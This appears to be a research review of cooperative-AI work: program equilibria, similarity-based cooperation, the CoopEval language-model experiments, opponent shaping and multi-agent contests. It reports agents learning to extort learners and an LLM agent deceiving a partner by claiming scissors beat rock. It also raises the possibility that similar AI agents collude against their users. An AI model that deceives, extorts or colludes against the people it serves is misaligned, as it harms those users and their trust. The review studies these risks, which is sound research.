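Oesterheld's own solution from 2019 needs no proofs. The program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. Two such programs don't simulate each other for ever, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, after about 100 levels on average, and the levels above copy that answer. A fund that always gave locally would get 50,000 one time in a hundred and 30,000 otherwise, an average of 30,200, which is less than the 40,000 it would get by cooperating. In *Characterising Simulation-Based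 Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) worked out more generally what programs of this kind can achieve.

Conitzer (2023), in a talk called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, described cooperation through shared source code as "very theoretical" and "probably very brittle". It is harder still for modern AI agents, because each would have to read a neural network as large as its own, and companies may have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. Even with full transparency, there are too many equilibria. In one, the first player always cooperates while the second cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, because the second player's program would always defect if the first asked for more.

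### Improving a bad outcome without agreeing on the winner

Players who can make binding agreements may still disagree about what would happen without one. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve. Neither will then accept an even split, because each thinks it can do better. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement in 2022 for situations like this. It leaves nobody worse off and doesn't change the players' reasons for choosing one move over another.

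In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example with payments. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their words at the same time, and then carry out actions fixed in advance for each pair of words. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player normally wouldn't concede, because swerving always earns more.

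| Words the players reveal | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

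Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which keeps the players' incentives exactly as they were. In both games, a player should dare only if it thinks the probability that the other will dare is below one sixth, so each player should make the same choice in the new game as in the original. Neither ends up worse off, whatever they would have done, and they don't have to agree on who would have won the original game.

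This partly answers the worry that a milder failure will tempt each side to demand more. A crash does less harm, but the gain from daring successfully shrinks in the same proportion. This reasoning assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, and a player who noticed only the milder crash might not do so. The players must also be able to make binding commitments and, in this version, transfer payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements available in many more randomly generated games than earlier methods did.

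*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) combines this idea with program equilibrium. Its programs first compute what they would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful for everyone, they renegotiate and replace it with a better one.

### Agents that are alike

Cooperation based on similarity requires less openness than cooperation based on reading code. In the example of the two farms, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both pump. If only one pumps, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose A's agent treats its own choice as evidence of B's and thinks there is a probability *p* that B's agent will choose the same way, perhaps because both run on the same model.

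If A holds back, it earns 3 when B matches and 0 when B does not, or 3*p* on average. If A pumps, it earns 1 when B matches and 5 when B does not, or *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* on average. Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. When *p* is 90 per cent, holding back earns an average of 2.7 and pumping earns 1.4. This is the reasoning used in evidential decision theory.

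A causal decision theorist rejects this reasoning. A's choice does not cause B's, so A should treat the probability that B holds back as a fixed value *q*. Holding back then earns A 3*q*, and pumping earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is always more. The agents' similarity may be evidence about *q*, but A cannot raise *q* by holding back. One reply is that two exact copies given the same input cannot choose differently, so it makes no sense for one to imagine pumping while its copy holds back. This reply is weaker for agents that are merely similar. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, and Conitzer and Oesterheld do not claim to settle the debate.

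In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Conitzer and three colleagues avoid the dispute by asking what the owners should choose before their agents meet. Each owner sets a threshold, and the agent cooperates only if the measured difference between the two agents is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. In their version of the dilemma, cooperating gives the other side 3, and defecting gives oneself 1.

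If both owners set the threshold at 1, both agents always cooperate. An owner who lowers it to 0.9 makes their own agent defect 20 per cent of the time, because the threshold has fallen by 0.1 and the gap has grown by 0.1. This raises the owner's payoff by 0.2. But the wider gap also makes the other agent defect 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the owner's payoff by 0.3. A causal decision theorist can accept this argument against lowering the threshold, because the owner's choice causes the change in the other agent's behaviour.

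The five researchers also proved that, with the right measure of difference, this single number can support every cooperative outcome that full access to code can. But small neural networks that started from random settings usually learned to defect. Networks that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

### Four mechanisms tested on language models

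By 2026 members of the lab were testing cooperation in language models. The main study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Emanuel Tewolde, Conitzer's doctoral student, holds a fellowship from the foundation, and Conitzer is a co-author. *CoopEval* changes the rules around four social dilemmas in ways that should make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents.

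The dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma, a small version of the quality game above, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players can contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who then decides whether to share the returns. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning). The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

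They tested four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but see a record of a new partner's past behaviour. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's former partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance. For the farms, the mediator could hold back for both if both delegate, and pump for a farm that delegates alone. A farm that refuses and pumps then earns 1, when it could have earned 3.
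- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract for the two farms could require anyone who pumps to pay 3 to a neighbour who holds back. A farm that pumps while its neighbour holds back then earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would earn by holding back too. If the neighbour pumps, holding back earns 0 + 3 = 3, while pumping earns 1. Each farm does better by holding back whatever the other does, so neither ends up paying. The payment works like the water authority's fine, but the farms agree on it themselves and the money goes to the neighbour who was harmed. Somebody still has to enforce the contract, and the experiment assumed that this would happen.

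In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
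| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and selection drove it out. With a mechanism, selection favoured models that cooperated. This is encouraging, but the simulation changed only how common each of the six models was. None of them could learn a new way to exploit the others, as an agent under commercial pressure might.

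The large differences between mechanisms are the most useful result, because theory did not predict them. Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that future rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that depend on them. They also noted that universal defection remains an equilibrium, so their theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not which mechanism a language model will use well.

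Strangely, with a reputation system, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators make the new incentives plain, while a reputation system leaves each agent to interpret a history. He also warns that the ranking applies only to these designs. The reputation systems, for example, gave the agents no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour.

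Contracts could also favour some players over others, because the models wrote them and chose one by vote. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The margins of error were large, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts. One principal can therefore do badly even when the average across players is high. Results from games this simple may also be weak evidence about future agents.

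### Similarity scores, including random ones

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the similarity idea experimentally in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told nine language models how similar each was to its opponent, from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer was again a co-author.

Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other got 0. With these payoffs, the calculation for the farms gives a threshold of 75 per cent. Many models instead calculated as if an opponent who did not match them would defect. Cooperating then earns 2*p* and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

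The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent and tended to reason like a causal decision theorist, treating the opponent as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at 100. The old philosophical dispute therefore has practical consequences, because two companies' models may follow opposing decision theories when they interact.

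The models were bad at distinguishing meaningful scores from meaningless ones. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the numbers as noise, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

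The researchers then replaced the invented scores with scores based on how pairs of models answered existing tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that the resulting scores led to almost constant defection, with an average payoff of 1.02. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. On tests of moral judgement or personality, scores based on measured agreement alone recovered about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

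More cooperation may not be good when agents have overestimated how alike they are. Someone could fake a high similarity score to make an agent cooperate, then exploit that agent. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that agents that really are alike could also use the score to collude against their users.

### Did the theory shape the experiments?

*CoopEval* could have been run without the theory that the foundation began funding in 2021. Its four mechanisms come from work published between 1960 and 2009, and none is among the lab's software-specific ideas. Other researchers had already tried repetition and contracts on language models, and *CoopEval* describes only mediation as new to such models. The lab's main contribution was people who knew the older theory well enough to put it into one framework and compare the mechanisms fairly.

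Even that contribution had several funders. Tewolde and Conitzer thank the foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and a fund belonging to the investor Jaan Tallinn. Their co-authors list other sources, including the German research ministry and the AI Safety Fund. A fellowship from the Future of Life Institute paid for Oesterheld's work on *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), another study of safe improvements.

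The similarity experiment owes more to the lab's theory. The 2022 paper assumed that agents would receive a trustworthy measure of how different they were, but didn't specify where it would come from. Kundu and colleagues took up that question. Someone would probably have run a similar experiment anyway, because the argument for cooperating with one's copy was well known by 1983 and other groups ran related tests on language models in 2026. But the theory gave the researchers a standard for judging the results. If a signal carries no information, the only equilibria in the 2022 model are those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. By that standard, cooperating because of a dice roll is a mistake, even if the result is good.

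The experiment also left out the part of the theory that would satisfy a causal decision theorist. In the 2022 model, making an agent more selfish also makes it measurably less similar to the other agent, so its owner loses the other side's cooperation. In the experiment, the similarity score was fixed before the game, so a model could defect without lowering it. A working system would need a score that falls when an agent becomes more likely to exploit its partner, and a general test of knowledge or personality might not detect that change.

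These experiments came about five years after the grant, and neither study tested program equilibrium or safe Pareto improvements. The 2023 agenda did not discuss language models. The agenda's most ambitious ideas still depend on conditions that companies have little reason to create on their own, such as agents that rivals can inspect and commitments that the agents' owners cannot secretly undo.

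## The Oxford and London grants: agents that shape how others learn

Most of the Carnegie Mellon theory is about agents whose programs are already written. Two other early grants funded research on agents that are still learning and can influence what their partners learn. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave £166,370 for 2021 to 2023 to Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford, which used the money to hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. In 2023 the foundation gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London for the project "Scaling Opponent Shaping".

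Opponent shaping means acting in a way that steers another agent's learning. Researchers call any other player an "opponent", even one worth cooperating with.

### Anticipating the other agent's next step

An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to earn more against the other agent as that agent behaves now. It makes no allowance for the fact that the other agent is adjusting too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule that does. Under this rule, known as LOLA, agent 1 predicts agent 2's next learning step and improves its own reward against the agent that will exist after that step:

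θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine how each agent behaves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent has five, which are its chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. V₁ and V₂ are the rewards the agents expect over the whole game. The gradient ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ raises agent 2's reward fastest, and η is the size of agent 2's step in that direction. Agent 1 then takes a step of size α up the gradient of V₁. Setting η to zero gives the ordinary learner.

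In practice, LOLA uses an approximation that adds one term to the ordinary step. This term is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2, multiplied by how much agent 1 can change the direction of agent 2's learning.

In the two-farm example, suppose A's agent always pumps the season after B pumps, and holds back with probability *r* the season after B holds back. B's agent ignores the past and holds back with probability *q* each season. With the earlier payoffs, A earns an average of 1 + 4*q* − *rq*(1 + *q*) per season, and B earns 1 − *q* + *rq*(4 − *q*).

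Let *r* start at 0 and *q* at 0.2. If A's agent treats *q* as fixed, raising *r* loses money at a rate of 0.24 per unit. B's agent loses by holding back, so it learns to pump, and both farms end up with 1. But a higher *r* makes holding back more attractive to B. Each unit of *r* adds 3.6 to the slope that B's agent follows, and each unit of *q* is worth 4 to A. If η is 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 4 × 3.6 = 1.44. That outweighs the loss of 0.24, so a LOLA agent raises *r* and starts to reward its neighbour.

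When *r* is above one half, B's best policy is to hold back every season. Under that policy, both farms earn 3 if *r* is 1, but A earns 3.8 and B earns 1.8 if *r* is 0.6. The method that teaches a neighbour to cooperate can therefore also teach it to accept a bad deal.

LOLA agents mostly learned the fair version, tit-for-tat, without being programmed to reciprocate. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for ordinary learners.

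The weak point was that these agents had exact access to each other's parameters, which a rival company would be unlikely to provide. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and earn a point for any coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. LOLA agents that could see each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent.

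### Shaping becomes extortion

LOLA came four years before the Oxford grant. The main shaping result from the grant period was the method in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022). LOLA looks one learning step ahead and needs a formula for how the other agent learns. The new method needs no such formula and treats shaping as a larger game, in which each move is a complete policy for the next episode of the ordinary game. The other agent takes a learning step after every episode. The shaper learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible over 100 such steps, so it can accept an early loss in order to earn more from the other agent later.

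In the prisoner's dilemma the average rewards per round were as follows.

| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Model-free shaper and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Model-free shaper and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two model-free shapers | −1.01 | −1.01 |

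The shaper first played tit-for-tat until the ordinary learner was cooperative, then alternated between extorting it and defecting outright. The learner's steps were too small to keep up, and it did worse than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it at least −2.

Slow learning was only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues trained the shaper against an opponent that had access to the shaper's next policy and could calculate a near-perfect response. The shaper still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation. It defected when the opponent defected, but cooperated only most of the time when the opponent cooperated, much like the farm with *r* at 0.6. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described such extortion strategies mathematically in 2012, and Lu and colleagues believe theirs was the first learning algorithm to discover one.

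The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained the shaper in two ways and reported the better result for each match. With the other training method, the shaper drew with LOLA, at about −1.03 and −1.02.

Two model-free shapers cooperated only after training that began with ordinary learners as partners and gradually replaced them with other shapers. In a version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, while the model-free pair averaged −0.01. The LOLA agents did badly because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve, which is a small example of the incompatible commitments that worry Clifton and DiGiovanni.

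The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* concludes that the method exposes ordinary learners and LOLA as unsafe for real-world use, and compares publishing the findings to disclosing a software vulnerability. It also reports a possible remedy. A shaper whose goal was the average reward of all players led every opponent tested to full cooperation. But this brings back the problem of the two farmers, because an owner who can buy an extortionate shaper has little reason to buy a generous one. Another defence is for everyone to use a shaper, but the article notes that an arms race in computing power could then favour those who can afford it.

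This is an awkward case under the foundation's own test of differential progress, because the same algorithm produced both the cooperation and the extortion, depending on the choice of goal and training partners.

### The London project

Khan's project tested whether shaping would still work in more complicated environments. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) replaced the two networks of the 2022 method with a single one called Shaper. They distinguished two kinds of memory, history and context. An agent needs history, the events of the current episode, to punish or reward. It uses context, the events across episodes, to tell how the other agent is learning. Shaper keeps both in one memory that it clears only after a whole series of episodes.

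In the plain prisoner's dilemma, Shaper extorted the ordinary learner even more effectively, earning −0.1 a round while the learner got −2.8. The rewards were much more equal in a grid-world version from Melting Pot, a suite of simulated game worlds. Players in this version collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Shaper earned 22.44 an episode and its partner 21.49, while two ordinary learners trained together earned 5.56 each.

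Shaper did this by picking up nearly all the coins early on, especially the "defect" ones, which left its partner mostly "cooperate" coins to learn with. That is a sensible strategy in this environment, but it relies on physically removing the coins that would tempt the partner to defect. When shapers of different designs played each other, the results depended heavily on the pairing. Shaper and a simpler design called the Good Shepherd earned 28.61 and 20.23, but Shaper and the 2022 method earned only 7.32 and 5.08, hardly better than ordinary learners.

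Khan and colleagues also found two faults in the Coin Game, which earlier studies had used as their harder test. An experienced shaper could grab every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner learned nothing. The positions of the players and coins also often revealed who had just defected, so an agent could retaliate without memory. Earlier successes in that game are therefore weaker evidence that shaping scales.

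### Language models that learn from one another

Another group at University College London ran the first test of shaping on language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, on repeated games of 20 rounds. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every game. The other was a shaper that updated only after every five games. The shaper's prompt gave the last round's moves and a running count of every outcome, which put Khan's history and context into plain text.

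Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and scored 1.00 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10, close to the most one-sided result the game allows. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past moves did not produce this effect, so the longer training horizon mattered.

Shaping also helped when the players' interests were closer. In the stag hunt, ordinary pairs earned 1.30 each because nine in ten settled for hares, while a shaper and its partner earned 3.96 each. The shaper also led its partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after the researchers changed its rewards to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. These experiments all used one small model that answered with a single word or letter, without writing out any reasoning.

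Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, aimed to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even though the models often started out fairly cooperative. LOLA was not a practical remedy, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. They instead used Advantage Alignment, a descendant of LOLA that requires less computation.

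An advantage is how much better a move turns out than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term to agent 1's training that multiplies agent 2's current advantage by a weighted sum of agent 1's own recent advantages. This term reinforces moves that help agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing well, and moves that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing badly. This produces something like tit-for-tat and takes little more computation than ordinary training.

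The most demanding test was a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players receive private rock-paper-scissors hands, exchange one message each, and then propose how to divide some coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Both players do best over time if they are honest and give the coins to whoever values them more. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three ways: to maximise its own reward, to maximise the two players' combined reward, and with Advantage Alignment.

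| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two combined-reward agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined-reward and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and combined-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The generous agents did best when playing with each other but terribly against a selfish agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against selfish agents. They also exploited the generous agents somewhat.

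To test that protection, Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to do little reasoning. The agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. A selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

This is the best evidence so far that shaping can make language models both cooperative and hard to exploit, but the training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. All three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed output, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. The method also requires access to the other agent's rewards during training, which is easy to get when one laboratory trains both agents but difficult when the agents belong to competitors.

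### When the weights stay fixed

In both studies, researchers shaped learning that changed a model's weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that most language-model agents run with fixed weights because continual retraining is expensive. Such an agent can learn during use only from its prompt, the conversation so far or a stored memory. LOLA's formula then predicts zero change in θ₂, even though the agent's behaviour may change completely after it reads one message.

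The broader idea does seem to carry over. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied small sequence models, which, like language models, predict what comes next from what came before. The models played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. An agent trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out which one it faced and adapt within a single game, with no change to its weights. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first.

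When two extorters met, each pulled the other towards cooperation during the game, and further training strengthened the effect. Agents that trained half the time against each other and half against random strategies also ended up cooperating. When the researchers told the agents whom they were playing, or trained them only against each other, the agents had no need to learn how to adapt and fell back into mutual defection.

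An agent with fixed weights can still be vulnerable to shaping, but the cooperative result depended on training that the agents' developers would have to arrange. If two companies each trained an agent only against copies of itself, the agents might not cooperate. Weis and colleagues used small models and one game, so applying their findings to commercial agents remains a hypothesis.

Some of the older tactics may also stop working. The 2022 shaper took advantage of a learner that could change only a little at a time, whereas a language model can switch strategy between rounds. The model may also recognise extortion from its training on human writing and refuse, as some people do in experiments even when refusing leaves them worse off. And if the model's owner clears its memory between deals, a shaper loses the benefit of its earlier shaping.

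Newer methods are moving towards these conditions. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets what the other agent believes, whereas earlier methods targeted its parameters. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to find an update rule that, after training, needs only an agent's own experience and payoffs. The rule had the highest average score in a tournament across five games, including against methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters. Like Weis and colleagues, they used small networks.

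Agents may also return to learning through weight updates. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that learning from context gave agents the largest gain of any single method, but adding weight updates to it gave the best results overall. If companies adopt that combination, the original research on shaping would apply more directly.

### What the money bought

The Oxford grant backed an idea that Foerster already championed. He had published LOLA and was setting up his laboratory anyway, and the 2022 paper credits the foundation only with sponsoring Schroeder de Witt, its third author. The grant probably sped up the work, but research on shaping would likely have continued without it.

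The London grant looks better for its size. It added a small amount to a public research grant and a university scholarship, and within two years Garcia Segura and colleagues had built Khan's two kinds of memory into their language-model shaper. A British research council funded their work. Piche and colleagues relied more on LOLA and its later refinements, which depended less on these two grants.

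That is a short time to get a useful result by the foundation's standards, if a test on language models counts as one. The clearest practical lesson so far is a warning that strangers can train an agent that keeps learning from its dealings with them.

Both researchers moved towards the safety of language models. Schroeder de Witt turned to the security of systems with many agents, and his research agenda, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), uses model-free shaping as a case study. This work follows fairly directly from the Oxford grant, because the extortion results are as relevant to security as to cooperation. Khan moved further from the original subject. His 2024 paper as lead author, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether a weaker judge can find the right answer by listening to two stronger models argue. Debate is mainly a way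 for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which is closer to the single-principal alignment work that the foundation leaves to others.

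## The contests: from simulated game worlds to language-model agents

Akbir Khan, who led the London project on shaping, also helped organise two contests that the Cooperative AI Foundation ran with Google DeepMind and university researchers. Both were part of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and tested whether AI agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. Entrants in 2023 used reinforcement learning to train agents to move around small game worlds, while those in 2024 built language-model agents that bargained and argued.

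The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $134,175 for the first contest, which drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

### Four game worlds and their bots

The 2023 contest used four worlds from Melting Pot, the Google DeepMind suite in which Khan had also tested his shapers. Each world is a flat grid, and an agent sees only the part near it.

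| World | Players | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean the river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, but players prefer different colours |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect "cooperate" or "defect" items, which decide how they play when they meet |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players claim walls and can break into their neighbours' rooms |

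Entrants could train in these worlds for as long as they liked, but the final test added unfamiliar partners. These were bots that the organisers had trained to behave in set ways, rather than rival entries (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, *Melting Pot Contest*, 2024). One kind cooperated until other players had defected on it twice, then defected for the rest of the game.

In "resident" scenarios, most players were the entry's agents and a few were bots. In "visitor" scenarios, a few of the entry's agents joined a group of bots. Entrants had to prepare for both, because a habit such as taking too many apples may do little harm when one agent has it but ruin the game world when most agents do. They could practise on 22 published scenarios, but the final ranking used 51 others.

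The score counted only the average reward of the entry's own agents. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the organisers set the worst published baseline in each scenario at 0 and the best at 1:

score = (entry's reward − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

If the baselines ran from 10 to 50 apples per agent, an entry that collected 60 would score 1.25. The organisers averaged the scores within each world and then across the four worlds. Because the scores had no upper limit, a team could make up for low scores in some worlds with a very high score in another. A team that scored 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would average 1.25 and beat a team that scored 1.2 in every world.

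### A visitor at the river

In one Clean Up scenario, six agents from the entry share the river and orchard with a visiting bot that cleans when others do. Players earn rewards only by eating apples, so each has an incentive to leave the cleaning to others.

The entry that won the contest handled this world with a fixed routine. Its agents walk to the western wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest go off to eat. The first cleaner leaves to eat if it has seen at least two other players in the water during the past 20 steps, and the second leaves if it has seen at least three. Either of them goes back to cleaning after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple.

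If the visitor sees the two cleaners at work and joins them, the first cleaner sees two others in the water and leaves for the orchard, and the visitor takes over its work. Each apple the first cleaner eats raises the entry's score, but apples the visitor eats don't affect it. Trivedi and colleagues observed entries doing much the same with reciprocating bots. The agents started to clean, waited for the bots to follow, and then went to eat.

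### A hand-written winner

Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, and eight beat the best baseline. Several of the eight used reinforcement learning, but the winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program by hand for each world. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots that worked as a secret handshake. If a neighbour did not perform the handshake, the agents claimed its walls and attacked it when they could.

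The winner's methods were an extreme case of a common pattern. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring entries often left the bots with low rewards, especially when the entries followed hand-written rules. In one recording, two agents from the same entry killed the only outsider and then shared the territory. The top two teams also did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams separately in each world and used several measures of social welfare.

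*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) casts further doubt on the scores as a measure of cooperation. It compared how each entry did in scenarios that required a given social skill and in scenarios that did not. High-scoring entries were more likely to do well where none of the seven skills analysed was needed, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no extra reward. Their evidence is limited because some skills were tested in only a handful of scenarios.

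The contest's most useful result was therefore about measuring cooperative intelligence, which the foundation defines as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The score measured how well agents achieved their goals, and the organisers had assumed that in these worlds, agents that did so would also promote the welfare of others.

### Concordia: the same test in words

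The 2024 contest moved to Concordia, a Google DeepMind framework that works like a tabletop role-playing game. A language model called the game master describes the situation to each agent. The agent replies in ordinary language with what it will say or try to do, and the game master works out what happens next.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. All entries ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote the code around it, which controlled what the agent remembered and what questions it worked through before acting. The organisers also limited the number of calls to the model, so a rich team could not win by buying more computing power.

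There were again several worlds, each with a different mixture of shared and conflicting interests:

- friends choose a pub, but each has a favourite and some pubs close unexpectedly;
- merchants haggle over fruit;
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, with time to talk before they choose.

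Entrants designed their agents without knowing which character an agent would play, what memories and personality it would receive, or whom it would meet. The organisers called this a "veil of ignorance", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The first stage of the evaluation used 14 new scenarios with the organisers' own background characters, again in resident and visitor versions. A few scenarios included uncooperative characters to test whether agents could protect themselves. In the second stage, which had no equivalent in 2023, the five best entries and a baseline called the "rational agent" played with one another.

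The haggling scenarios were quite different from guarding a river. In one, an entry plays Maeve Parsnipvale, who is selling apples to a customer called Linnea. Maeve admits the apples are bruised but suggests they would make a good pie. She says she paid two coins for each and offers them for one and a half. When Linnea proposes one coin, Maeve calls that a bit low and asks for one and a quarter, and they reach a deal. The two-coin claim is odd because it would mean Maeve is selling at a loss. It could be a bluff or a small model's mistake.

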